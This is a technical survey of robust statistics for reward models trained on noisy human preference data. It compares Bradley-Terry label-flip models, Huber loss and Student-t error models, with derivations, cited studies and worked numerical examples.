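# Student-t error models and Huber loss for reward models trained on noisy human preferences

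## Reward models, wrong labels and how robustness is measured

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response written by an AI system. Developers fit it to human judgements of quality, then train a language model to produce responses that score well. A weakness of this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, is that some of the judgements are mistaken and some are little better than guesses. Robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay reliable when part of the data is bad, has two classic remedies. Huber loss caps the influence of an observation that is far from the model's prediction, while a Student-t error model reduces that influence as the observation gets further away. A third approach includes the probability of a wrong label in the model. The right choice for a reward model depends on what the labels record and how they go wrong.

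### From two responses to a score

Most human feedback comes as preference pairs, in which a person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at Anthropic built HH-RLHF, a public dataset of such pairs. They recruited workers on the crowdsourcing site MTurk and the freelancing site Upwork. The workers chatted with a language model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In sessions meant to provoke bad behaviour, they chose the more harmful one. The interface also recorded how strong each preference was, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest alike. They spot-checked the workers' writing but did not screen anyone on the quality of the labels.

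Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers usually collected only one label per pair so they could cover more pairs. Some newer datasets have more labels per pair. Wang, Zeng and colleagues, in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), required three to five annotators per pair and kept the three judgements that agreed best.

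To make the reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. The margin m of a preference pair is the score of the response labelled better minus the score of the other. The Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, turns the margin into a probability that a person would choose as the label records:

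σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable. That amounts to minimising the average, over all pairs, of the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss(m) = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m))

The loss is 0.05 at a margin of 3, 0.69 at 0 and 3.05 at −3. Its slope is −σ(−m), so the upward push on each pair's margin equals the probability that the model assigns to the opposite label. This push is close to 0 when the model confidently predicts the given label and close to 1 when it confidently predicts the opposite one. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged.

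Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies this loss directly to the language model. As Zhou, Wu and colleagues explain in *SquareχPO*, it replaces the separate reward model with an implicit reward, which is a multiple of the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the language model to its probability under a fixed reference model. Results on how wrong labels affect DPO are therefore relevant to reward models too.

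### Two noisy impressions and one sign

The logistic curve in the Bradley-Terry model has a psychological reading that goes back to Louis Thurstone's work of 1927, which Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, set out. Suppose responses A and B have true qualities λA and λB. A person does not perceive these exactly, but forms two impressions, λA + eA and λB + eB, where eA and eB are random errors. The person prefers A whenever

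(λA − λB) + (eA − eB) > 0

and reports only the sign of that sum. Its size never reaches the dataset. A narrow win and an overwhelming one leave the same record, and nobody can look up the error behind any one label.

The distribution of the errors determines the shape of the curve. If a person's impression averages many small stimuli, the errors are approximately normal and the result is the Thurstone–Mosteller model. If the impression follows the strongest of many stimuli, the errors typically have a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve that describes maxima). The difference of two such errors is exactly logistic, which gives the Bradley–Terry model. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) covers both models with one formula, in which the probability of preferring A to B is F(λA − λB), where F is the cumulative distribution function of symmetric noise. F is the link function,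 and making it heavy-tailed is one way to bring Student-t errors into a preference model. Hamilton and colleagues note that the normal and logistic versions usually give very similar fitted models, so the choice between them hardly matters in practice.

The logistic curve fits new data well. Bai and colleagues compared their reward model's margins with how often workers chose the higher-scoring response, and found very good agreement for a model trained only on helpfulness data. But the model learned the scale of its margins from the same kind of labels, so we can't tell from good calibration whether workers were unsure or their choices were recorded wrongly.

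### Four kinds of bad judgement

The mildest case is a near-tie decided by chance. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged their margins for every training pair. In one pair, the user wanted help with an outdoor running routine. One reply asked what kind of running they were interested in, and the other asked what kind of program they were looking for. The average margin was 0.0027, so the label carries almost no information, whichever reply the worker picked.

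Labels can also be flipped on pairs where one reply is clearly better. For the prompt "How do you study for a test efficiently?" the ten models gave an average margin of −5.86. All ten had trained on this label, yet all strongly preferred the reply it marked as worse. The worker could have misclicked or lost track of whether the task was to pick the more helpful reply or the more harmful one.

Systematic bias makes many labels wrong in the same direction. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying is not helpful, but the workers often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work. Collecting more labels from the same workers would only reinforce this error.

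Extreme ratings can arise when annotators score responses instead of picking the better one. An annotator who types 10 instead of 1 on a ten-point scale makes a nine-point error. Software can make such errors on a large scale. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of ratings by GPT-4. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. Statisticians devised Huber loss and t errors for data like these scores, where an error has a visible size.

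The Bradley-Terry model has room for the near-tie and hardly any for the flip. At a margin of zero it predicts that the label will go either way half the time, so a surprising outcome there is no surprise at all. As the true margin grows, the predicted chance of the "wrong" label falls towards zero exponentially. Recording errors do not behave like that. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) treats them as a second stage: a person first chooses as Bradley-Terry predicts, and something outside the choice then reverses the record. If the reversal strikes at random with probability ε, the chance of a given label changes from p to

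q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

which is the form that *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) uses to estimate a flip rate from data. However clear the pair, q never falls below ε. With ε at 5%, the chance that the label names the worse response is as follows.

| True margin between the responses | Bradley-Terry alone | With 5% random flips |
|---|---|---|
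| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 29.2% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 5.2% |
| 9 | 0.012% | 5.0% |

Label flips make no difference when two responses are exactly tied, because both labels are already equally likely. At a margin of 9, flips make the wrong label about 400 times as likely as Bradley-Terry allows. A model fitted with the plain loss can account for such labels only by shrinking its margins, and because all pairs share the same parameters, the margins of other pairs shrink too. This analysis does not cover systematic bias. If annotators favor impressive-looking links, responses with those links appear better to them, and Bradley-Terry fits the bias as it would any other preference.

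### What agreement rates can and cannot tell

Annotators often disagree. In the data for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected by 2020, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% (± 1.5) agreement among the contractors who produced their training data and 77.3% (± 1.3) among a separate group. Bai and colleagues reported the lowest of the well-known figures that same year, about 63% agreement between Anthropic researchers and crowd workers, based on some 320 pairs that they suspected were a poor sample.

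Newer measurements are close to these. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement for human annotators on 300 pairs. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts in the relevant occupation spent over an hour on each comparison and agreed 71% of the time. Wu had 50 new participants judge HH-RLHF pairs, and they matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. The 0.89 that Wang and colleagues report for HelpSteer3 is not comparable with these percentages, because it is a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. They also calculated it after removing outlying judgements and the most disputed pairs.

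An agreement rate of 73% does not mean that 27% of the labels are wrong. Two people who each choose response A with probability p, and never slip, agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p is 0.84 on every pair, they agree 73% of the time without a single flip. Now suppose instead that every pair has an obvious winner and that each label flips independently 16% of the time. Agreement is again 73%. More generally, if A is the average agreement rate between annotators who err independently and at random, the flip rate can be at most

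(1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

and it can be as low as zero. OpenAI's figures thus put a ceiling of about 16% on random flips and no floor under them. Even the ceiling fails if annotators share a bias, because shared mistakes count as agreement.

Direct evidence suggests that much of the disagreement comes from hard choices. In OpenAI's summarization project, researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, 80% of the easiest and 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion may have corrected oversights or led one researcher to adopt the other's taste. People also change their own judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and picked the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called it much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. These rates are imprecise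 because there were only 75 comparisons, but differences between people cannot explain the changed judgments. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), however, traces many disagreements between people to length, format, personal taste and attitudes to refusals, where neither label need be an error.

Some HH-RLHF labels are flipped. Wang and colleagues sorted held-out pairs by the ten reward models' average margin and had GPT-4 judge them too. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. The middle group looks like near-ties and the bottom group like flips, unless GPT-4 and the reward models share a preference that the workers lacked. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative average margin, but this again overstates the flip rate, since many of those margins were close to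 zero. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes a stricter audit of the HH-RLHF test set, which flagged 450 of 8,552 pairs as suspicious. A single arbitrator judged 191 of these to be errors, or 2.2% of the whole set, while a majority verdict put the number at 118. The audit did not examine the other 8,102 pairs, so the true rate may well be higher.

Asking annotators to check their own labels would not establish how many are wrong either. Wu secretly swapped some of the participants' choices and asked them to justify the response they had supposedly picked. Participants did not notice the swap in 91% of 200 trials.

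### Contamination, influence and leverage

Robust statistics describes bad data with the ε-contamination model, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964. A share 1 − ε of the observations comes from the assumed distribution F, and a share ε, the contamination rate, comes from some other distribution G:

(1 − ε)F + εG

G. Zhou and colleagues apply the same definition to preference labels, with a separate and arbitrary source of bad labels for each pair. Random flips are the special case in which the bad source reverses the person's choice, which gives the formula for q above. The definition also covers less benign errors. In simulations, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares random flips with flips that concentrate on clear-cut pairs and with flips tied to a feature irrelevant to the true preference, as when an annotator is biased.

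The influence of an observation is how far it moves the fitted parameters. Let T(F) be the estimate that a method gives for data with distribution F, and let δz be a distribution that puts all its weight on one observation z. The influence of z is the change in the estimate per unit of contamination, for a very small amount of contamination at z:

IF(z) = limit as ε → 0 of [T((1 − ε)F + εδz) − T(F)] / ε

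For an average, the influence function at a data point z is z minus the mean, which has no upper limit. If one of nine ratings should be 1 and someone types 10, the average rises by one point. The median moves at most to the next rating in sorted order.

For a method that minimises an average loss, influence depends on the slope of the loss. Write r for a residual, the observed number minus the model's prediction, and ψ(r) for the slope of the loss at r. With squared error ψ(r) grows in proportion to r. With Huber loss it levels off. A method is redescending if

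ψ(r) → 0 as r → ±∞

so that an extreme enough observation loses nearly all its pull, as happens with Student-t errors. For preference pairs the margin takes the place of the residual, and the pull of a label is σ(−m). As m falls towards minus infinity this pull rises to 1 and stays there. The Bradley-Terry loss therefore limits the pull of a contradicted label but does not redescend.

Surprise is only half of influence. The other half is leverage, the extra pull of an observation whose input features are unusual. In ordinary linear regression, where x is the list of features of one observation and X the table of features for all of them, its leverage is

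h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and gives the share of an observation's value that goes into its own fitted value. For a preference pair, x is the difference between the features of the two responses. A pair in which one response is a long block of code has high leverage in a dataset of small talk, because few other pairs constrain what the model learns about code.

With a reward that is linear in the features, the two halves multiply:

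IF = H⁻¹ · σ(−m) · x

where H is the average curvature of the loss over the data. (For a neural network, the gradient of the margin with respect to the parameters plays the part of x.) The factor σ(−m) never exceeds 1, but x has no such cap. A mildly surprising flip on an odd pair can therefore shift a reward model further than a glaring flip on an ordinary one.

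## The case for Huber loss

Huber loss suits numerical data such as ratings, where the size of an error can be measured. It equals squared error for small residuals, but a rating's influence on the fit stops growing once its residual exceeds a threshold k.

### Clipping the residual

Let r be the residual divided by the noise scale s. Huber loss is

ρ(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ k

ρ(r) = k|r| − k²/2 if |r| > k

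The two pieces meet at k with the same height and the same slope. The slope is the residual clipped at k:

ψ(r) = max(−k, min(k, r))

Dividing the slope by the residual gives the weight of an observation relative to least squares:

w(r) = min(1, k/|r|)

A residual at twice the threshold k gets half the weight it would get under least squares, and one at ten times k gets a tenth. With a very large k, the method is least squares. As k approaches zero, it approaches least absolute error, which for estimating a single quantity means taking the median.

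The weights reduce the problem to a series of ordinary weighted fits, a procedure known as iteratively reweighted least squares:

1. Fit the model roughly, for example by least absolute error, and compute the residuals.
2. Estimate s from the median absolute deviation. This is the median distance of the residuals from their own median, multiplied by 1.4826 to match the standard deviation of normal noise.
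3. Divide the residuals by s and give each observation the weight min(1, k/|r|).
4. Refit by weighted least squares, recompute the residuals and return to step 3 until the estimates settle.

Step 2 needs a robust scale because outliers inflate the ordinary standard deviation, which would raise the threshold and give the outliers more influence. Loh (2023) warns in *Robust statistics* that a badly chosen scale can make the estimates much less precise.

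Suppose nine people rate a response 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, but one of them types 10 instead of 1. The average rises from 2.56 to 3.56. The median stays at 3 and the median absolute deviation stays at 1, so s is 1.48, and with k = 1.5 the threshold is 2.22 points. The mistyped rating is seven points from the median and gets a weight of 0.32, while the other eight keep a weight of 1. The weighted average is 3.03 and stays there after further rounds. If the scale had no upper end and the typo were 100, the plain average would be 13.56 and the Huber estimate would still be 3.03.

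The example also shows the main complaint about Huber loss, which is that it caps an outlier's pull but never reduces it below that cap. The eight correct ratings average 2.75, so the typo still adds 0.28 to the estimate, and it would add the same amount if it were a million. The pulls of outliers on the same side also add up. A redescending method could bring the estimate close to 2.75.

In return, Huber loss is convex. In a linear model it has no false minima, and the solution is unique unless the data leave some direction undetermined. The starting point therefore doesn't matter, whereas a method that dismisses distant observations can settle on different answers depending on which observations looked distant at the start. Estimating the scale along with the coefficients θ usually spoils convexity, but Loh describes a way round this that Huber found. It minimises

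Σ [ρ((yᵢ − xᵢᵀθ)/σ) + a] σ

over θ and σ together, with a constant a that makes the estimates consistent. This function is convex in both.

Convexity is less of a benefit for a reward model. The fitting problem is convex if developers fit only a final linear layer on fixed features, but once they train the whole network, it has many minima under any loss. Huber loss still caps how much each rating can influence the fit, because gradient descent can use the clipped slope directly.

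### Why the worst case leads to a clip

Huber's justification from 1964 doesn't depend on clipping being convenient. Donoho and Montanari (2015), in *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators*, describe it as a game. A statistician chooses the slope ψ, and an opponent then chooses the distribution F of the errors from the ε-contamination model, with the standard normal distribution Φ as the assumed part and any symmetric distribution H as the bad part. The statistician pays the variance of the estimate, which in large samples, after multiplying by the number of observations, is

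V(ψ, F) = E[ψ(r)²] / (E[ψ′(r)])²

For least squares this equals (1 − ε) + ε·E_H[r²]. If 5% of the errors have a standard deviation of 10, the variance is 5.95 instead of 1, and wilder errors raise it without limit. A slope that never exceeds k puts a ceiling on the payment. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, derives it as

V ≤ [(1 − ε)E_Φ[ψ²] + εk²] / [(1 − ε)² (E_Φ[ψ′])²]

For the clipped slope, the opponent reaches this ceiling by placing all the contamination beyond ±k, where each bad observation adds the maximum possible amount to the numerator and nothing to the denominator.

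Many distributions do that. The least favourable one, against which no other slope would help the statistician either, has the density

f₀(r) = (1 − ε)/√(2π) · e^(−ρ(r))

It is normal in the middle and has exponential tails beyond k. When the error distribution is known, maximum likelihood gives the lowest variance, and its slope is −f₀′/f₀. For this density that slope is r in the middle and ±k in the tails, which is the clip. The statistician can't improve on clipping against f₀, and the opponent can't improve on f₀ against clipping, so neither has a reason to move. The threshold follows from the requirement that f₀ integrate to 1:

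2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε)

where φ is the normal density. With 5% contamination k comes to about 1.40, and the variance is at most 1.26 whatever symmetric distribution the bad errors have.

Exponential tails are lighter than those of a t distribution, and Huber had expected the worst-case distribution to have much heavier tails. But an error of a hundred units is easy to recognize, so a method designed for such errors could discount it. Errors from a distribution with exponential tails are harder to separate from ordinary ones.

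Supporters of Huber loss think the best reason to use it is that they need only a rough upper limit on how much of the data is bad and don't have to know what the bad data look like. A Student-t model assumes one family of tails. Huber loss also loses little efficiency on clean data. *Robust Regression with Student's T* (Ng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites k = 1.345 as the conventional choice, which keeps about 95% of the efficiency of least squares under normal noise. In the paper's simulations with normal errors and with t errors, Huber's estimator and a t model with estimated ν had comparable coefficient errors when the number of features was moderately large.

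In 1968, Frank Hampel asked which slope of the loss gives the lowest variance under exactly normal errors if no observation may have more than a given influence. Loh shows that for estimating a single mean, the answer is again Huber's clipped slope, with a different k for each limit on influence.

The 1964 argument is weakest in its assumption that errors are symmetric. Annotators who hit 10 instead of 1 all err in the same direction, which shifts the estimate as well as making it noisier. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, reworked the problem for asymmetric contamination and optimised bias and variance together. With 5% of errors far out on one side and k = 1.40, the Huber estimate is off by about 0.09 noise standard deviations. The median, which minimises the worst-case bias, is still off by 0.07. More data won't remove either bias. With 10,000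 ratings of the same quantity, the Huber estimate's random error would be only about 0.01, so nearly all of its error would be bias.

The full capped pull therefore does the most harm when errors are one-sided. It does less harm under symmetric errors, and Huber saw a benefit in it. Donoho and Montanari report that he considered his estimator's finite worst-case variance at every contamination rate below 100% a notable advantage over Hampel's redescending method.

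### A threshold that grows with the data

Noise can be lopsided even when every rating is genuine. Ratings of good responses may bunch near the top of the scale, with a few very low ones from people who disliked something. If the aim is to predict the average rating, Huber loss with a fixed threshold gives the low ratings too little weight, and collecting more ratings does not remove the resulting bias.

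Sun, Zhou and Fan (2017), in *Adaptive Huber Regression*, let the threshold grow with the sample. They write it as τ, in the units of the ratings. When the noise has finite variance, the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/τ, so a larger threshold reduces it, but large errors then get more pull. The balance they recommend is

τ = τ₀ √(n/t)

where n is the number of observations, τ₀ is at least the noise standard deviation and t sets the level of confidence. For a linear model with d features and enough data, the distance between the estimated and true coefficients is then at most

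C τ₀ √(d·t/n)

with probability at least 1 − (2d + 1)e^(−t). The constant C depends on the features.

Adaptive Huber regression protects against an unlucky sample. Suppose the noise is only known to have finite variance. Reducing the chance that the error exceeds its bound from 1% to 0.01% requires a bound ten times as large for a plain average, but at most 1.4 times as large for adaptive Huber regression, because its bound depends on that chance only through a logarithm. *A New Perspective on Robust M-Estimation* (Zhou, Bose and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to testing many hypotheses at once, where a rare failure in any one estimate matters.

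The guarantee weakens if the variance is infinite. When the noise has finite moments only up to order 1 + δ, for δ below 1, the error falls as n^(−δ/(1+δ)). At δ = 0.5, halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four. Sun and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better if the noise may have any shape with those moments. *Computationally Efficient and Statistically Optimal Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2023) attributes the slow rate to the lack of regularity conditions on the noise density in Sun and colleagues' analysis. For symmetric noise, Adomaityte, Defilippis and colleagues (2023) found in *High-dimensional robust regression under heavy-tailed data* that well-tuned Huber regression kept the usual rate even under infinite variance.

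Sun and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 observations and five features, choosing the constant in the threshold by cross-validation. Under normal noise, the average coefficient error was 0.566 for adaptive Huber and 0.567 for least squares. Under t noise with 1.5 degrees of freedom, the errors were 0.81 and 1.36, and under heavily skewed log-normal noise, they were 3.92 and 8.53.

Adaptive Huber regression does not protect against a fixed share of bad data, and Sun and colleagues distinguish their aim from robustness in Huber's contamination model. The threshold rises with the number of ratings, which gives each gross error more influence. Their practical rule sets τ near σ√(n/log n), where n is the number of ratings and σ is their standard deviation. That is 4.7σ for 100 ratings and 33σ for 10,000. On a ten-point scale with σ = 1.5, the second threshold would be 49 points, far larger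 than any plausible residual, so the method becomes least squares. The threshold rises more slowly when there are many features. *Distributed Adaptive Huber Regression*, a 2021 paper on data spread over several machines, gives its order as σ√(n/(d + log n)), where d is the number of features, or about 1.6σ for 10,000 ratings and 4,096 features. Adaptive Huber regression suits ratings that are honest but occasionally extreme, while a fixed k is safer if a steady 5% are typing errors.

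### Unusual inputs and scarce data

Clipping limits the residual's contribution to influence but not leverage, the contribution of the features x. The influence formula Loh gives for linear regression has the same form as the one for preference pairs, with ψ(r) in place of σ(−m), so the contribution of x is unbounded in both.

A line through the origin, fitted to twenty observations at x = 1 and y = 1 with noise scale 1 and k = 1.4, has a slope of 1. Adding one wrong observation at x = 10 and y = 0 lowers the slope to 0.17 with least squares and 0.30 with Huber loss, so a single bad point in 21 removes most of the signal despite Huber loss's clipping. If the bad point is at x = 100 instead, both methods give 0.002, because the line passes so close to the bad point that its residual is only 0.2 and Huber loss gives it full weight.

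Remedies for extreme features go beyond the loss. Loh describes estimators that also reduce an observation's weight when its features are extreme, while Sun and colleagues truncate the features themselves. They tried this on 59 cancer cell lines, predicting the level of one protein from the activity of 17,924 genes. The mean absolute error was 7.64 for the lasso (least squares with a penalty that drops most features), 6.74 for adaptive Huber and 5.76 when they truncated the features as well. However, this is only one protein in a small sample, and extreme features aren't always harmful. When Adomaityte and colleagues gave the features very heavy tails but kept the noise variance finite, the error fell faster with more data than it did with ordinary features. Discounting a response because it is unusual loses useful information if its rating is sound.

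Huber's original guarantee also assumes far more observations than parameters. Donoho and Montanari worked out what happens when the two grow together, with m observations per parameter and normally distributed features. The lowest worst-case variance that any choice of threshold can achieve becomes

1 / (I − 1/m)

where I is the Fisher information of the least favourable distribution, the inverse of the worst-case variance in the classical setting. With 5% contamination the variance rises from 1.26 to 1.68 at five observations per parameter and 3.38 at two. If I is no larger than 1/m, no threshold keeps it finite. At two observations per parameter that happens once contamination reaches about 19%. In a simulation with 500 observations and 250 parameters, Donoho and Montanari placed the bad errors at ±2 and then at ±100. At 5% contamination the standard error rose only from 1.59 to 1.84,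 but at 18.75% it went from 1.99 to 37.88.

Adomaityte and colleagues studied the same regime with heavy-tailed noise and compared Huber regression with the Bayes-optimal error, the lowest that any method could reach. With the best threshold but only a small, fixed ridge penalty on the squared size of the coefficients, Huber regression fell short of that optimum. The best threshold could also jump abruptly as the amount of data per parameter changed. When they tuned the ridge penalty as well, Huber regression reached or nearly reached the optimum at every contamination level. They derived these results with the replica method from statistical physics, which is not rigorous, but simulations with 1,000 features agreed closely.

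This result is a reason not to use Huber loss without regularisation, and a fairly good reason to use it with a tuned penalty. The setting is relevant to reward models because a linear layer on 4,096 fixed features, fitted to 8,000 ratings, has about two ratings per parameter. A developer in that position should tune the penalty together with k, since the best value of one depends on the other.

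## The case for Student-t errors

A Student-t error model assumes that large errors are uncommon but plausible. If a rating lies a hundred noise scales from its prediction, the most likely explanation under this model is that the rating is bad, so it has almost no influence on the fit. Under Huber loss, the same rating has as much influence as one just past the threshold.

Supporters also like to state their assumptions about the data openly. Box (1979), in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, argued that statisticians were wrong to invent ad hoc robust estimators and should apply classical methods to more realistic models. According to *Bayesian Robustness to Outliers in Linear Regression and Ratio Estimation* (2016), Box and Tiao introduced the first robust Bayesian regression in 1968, and West extended it in 1984 to a family of heavy-tailed errors that includes the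 t distribution. In 1989 Lange, Little and Taylor developed a general maximum likelihood framework for t errors, which handles one response variable or several at once, according to Ng and colleagues.

### A pull that rises and then fades

With r for the residual divided by the noise scale s, the density of an observation is

f = Γ((ν+1)/2) / (s √(πν) Γ(ν/2)) · (1 + r²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The degrees of freedom ν control the tails. As ν grows the distribution approaches the normal, and at ν = 1 it is the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. Martin and Mortlock (2024), in *Robust Bayesian regression in astronomy*, compare tails by the share of observations more than three scale units from the centre. It is 1 in 370 for the normal distribution, 5.8% at ν = 3 and about one in five at ν = 1.

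Taking minus the log gives the loss, apart from a constant that depends on ν:

ρ(r) = ((ν+1)/2) · log(1 + r²/ν) + log s

The pull and the weight follow from it as they did for Huber loss:

ψ(r) = (ν+1)r / (ν + r²)

w(r) = (ν+1) / (ν + r²)

For small residuals the pull grows almost in proportion to r, as in least squares. For large ones it shrinks roughly as (ν+1)/r. The turning point follows from the derivative of the pull,

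ψ′(r) = (ν+1)(ν − r²) / (ν + r²)²

which is zero at r = √ν. The pull there is (ν+1)/(2√ν), its maximum. With ν = 4 it peaks at 1.25, two noise scales from the prediction, and then falls towards zero, so the method is redescending. The table compares it with Huber loss at k = 1.345.

| Residual | Least-squares pull | Huber pull | t pull | Huber weight | t weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 1 | 1.18 |
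| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.345 | 1.25 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.345 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.345 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.345 | 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.0005 |

The two methods differ little up to three noise scales. At ten, the Huber pull is nearly three times as strong as the Student-t pull, and at a hundred it is 27 times as strong. These figures use the same s for both methods, but a t model that estimates its own scale gets a smaller s. For normal noise and ν = 4, an equation in *Theoretical properties of Bayesian Student-t linear regression* (Gagnon and Hayashi, 2022) gives an s of about 0.83 standard deviations, so the t pull peaks at about 1.7 standard deviations.

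In the earlier example of nine ratings, one person typed 10 instead of 1 and the Huber estimate was 3.03. With the same scale of 1.48, a t model with ν = 4 gives 2.95. If the typo is 100, the t estimate falls to 2.79, close to the 2.78 it gives without the typo.

### Each rating with its own hidden variance

The t distribution also describes a simple story about how ratings go wrong. Suppose that all noise is normal but that annotators are sometimes careful and sometimes distracted. Each observation then has a hidden precision u, and its noise has variance s²/u. If u follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and shape ν/2, averaging over the unknown u gives

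∫ √u · e^(−ur²/2) · u^(ν/2 − 1) · e^(−νu/2) du ∝ (ν + r²)^(−(ν+1)/2)

This is the t density up to a constant. A small ν means that precision varies widely from one observation to the next.

The expression under the integral also shows what a residual reveals about u. As a function of u, it is a gamma density with shape (ν+1)/2 and rate (ν + r²)/2, so the expected precision given r is

E[u | r] = (ν+1) / (ν + r²)

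which is exactly the weight w(r). With ν = 4, an observation ten noise scales from its prediction has an expected precision of 0.05, a twentieth of the average.

If the precisions were known, fitting the model would be ordinary weighted least squares. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between estimating them and refitting:

1. Start from the same rough fit and robust scale as for Huber loss.
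2. Compute every residual r and its expected precision w = (ν+1)/(ν + r²).
3. Refit by weighted least squares with these weights, and set s² to the average of w times the squared residual in the original units.
4. Return to step 2 until the estimates settle.

The loop is almost the same as the one for Huber loss, except that the weight formula is different and the scale comes from the likelihood instead of a separate robust estimate. Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977), in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, showed that the likelihood never falls from one round to the next.

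The algorithm carries over to neural networks, where step 3 becomes training on a weighted squared error. In *Robust Neural Network Regression for Offline and Online Learning*, Briegel and Tresp tested this on three real datasets with networks of six or seven hidden units, estimating ν along with the other parameters. Over 50 random splits of each dataset, t errors reduced the squared error on test data by 4 to 5% compared with normal errors. They then added random errors to between 0.5% and 25% of the training targets in one dataset, and the t model did better at every error rate. A reward model trained on ratings is a much larger network, but the regression problem has the same form. Briegel and Tresp did not compare t errors with Huber loss.

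### What a likelihood adds and what it costs

Because the t model is a full probability model, it comes with standard errors. The Fisher information that Ng and colleagues give implies that in a linear model the coefficients have approximate covariance

s² · (ν+3)/(ν+1) · (XᵀX)⁻¹

The Student-t likelihood can also be used to compare the model with others, including one with normal errors, and can form part of a larger model. *Robustness for general design mixed models using the t-distribution* (Staudenmayer, Lake and Wand, 2009) puts t errors into mixed models, which could give each annotator a separate level of strictness.

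In a Bayesian analysis, combining the t likelihood with a prior gives a posterior distribution, which describes the remaining uncertainty about every parameter. Martin and Mortlock generated 12 points around a line and moved one of them about 20 standard deviations away. The posterior from the t model agreed with that from a normal model fitted without the outlier, so there was no need to find and delete it. On real measurements of 39 quasars, the estimated slope was 1.40 ± 0.60 with a normal model and 2.00 ± 0.33 with the t model. The difference shows that the choice of error distribution affects the estimate, but the narrower range does not prove the t model right, because the true slope is unknown.

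Having a likelihood is less of an advantage over Huber loss than supporters sometimes suggest. Gagnon and Desgagné (2024) point out in *On a fundamental difference between Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness* that Huber loss also corresponds to a proper density. This is the least favourable density from Huber's worst-case argument. Box's complaint applies better to Tukey's biweight, a redescending method that gives zero weight to observations beyond a threshold. Its loss is flat there, and no proper density has a flat tail. The reliability of the standard errors also depends on the assumed distribution. The formula above holds if the noise is t-distributed, and Gagnon and Hayashi use a different one when it is normal.

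If the noise is normal, the t model still gives the right coefficients in large samples, but with ν = 4 their variance is about 10% higher than under least squares. Huber loss with the conventional threshold increases the variance by about 5%. *Robustness Properties of the Student t Based Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Estimator* reports simulations of how well several methods estimate a single value from 25 observations. With normal noise, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.205 for the mean, 0.213 for a t model with ν = 5 and 0.248 for the median. When a tenth of the observations had nine times the noise of the rest, the standard deviations were 0.206 for the mean, 0.081 for the t model and 0.088 for the median.

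Skewed noise is a bigger problem because the t distribution is symmetric. In the same simulations, one noise distribution had a mean of zero, a standard deviation of 2 and a long upper tail. With unlimited data, the median would converge to −0.61, the t estimate with ν = 5 to −0.51 and the t estimate with ν = 1 to −0.77. Assuming heavier tails made the bias worse because it discounted more of the genuine upper tail. A small ν is therefore risky for predicting the average rating when ratings bunch at one end of the scale, and adaptive Huber regression handles that case better.

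### Several optima

The t loss is concave wherever |r| exceeds √ν, so the objective is not convex and can have several minima. Suppose five people rate a response 2, four people rate it 9, and the noise scale is 1. Huber loss with k = 1.345 has a single minimum at 3.08. The t loss with ν = 4 has minima at 2.47 and 8.12, and at each one it gives the more distant group of ratings little weight, as outliers. The likelihood is higher at 2.47, but EM or gradient descent started near 9 will converge to 8.12.

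The usual precaution is to start from a robust fit such as the median or a Huber regression. Neural networks trained with t errors also have a problem early in training. Their predictions are still poor, so many correct ratings have large residuals, and a redescending loss gives the worst-predicted ones little influence when the network has yet to fit them. Estimating s during training reduces the problem, since a poor fit makes s large and the scaled residuals small. Training can also begin with squared error or Huber loss and switch to the t loss later.

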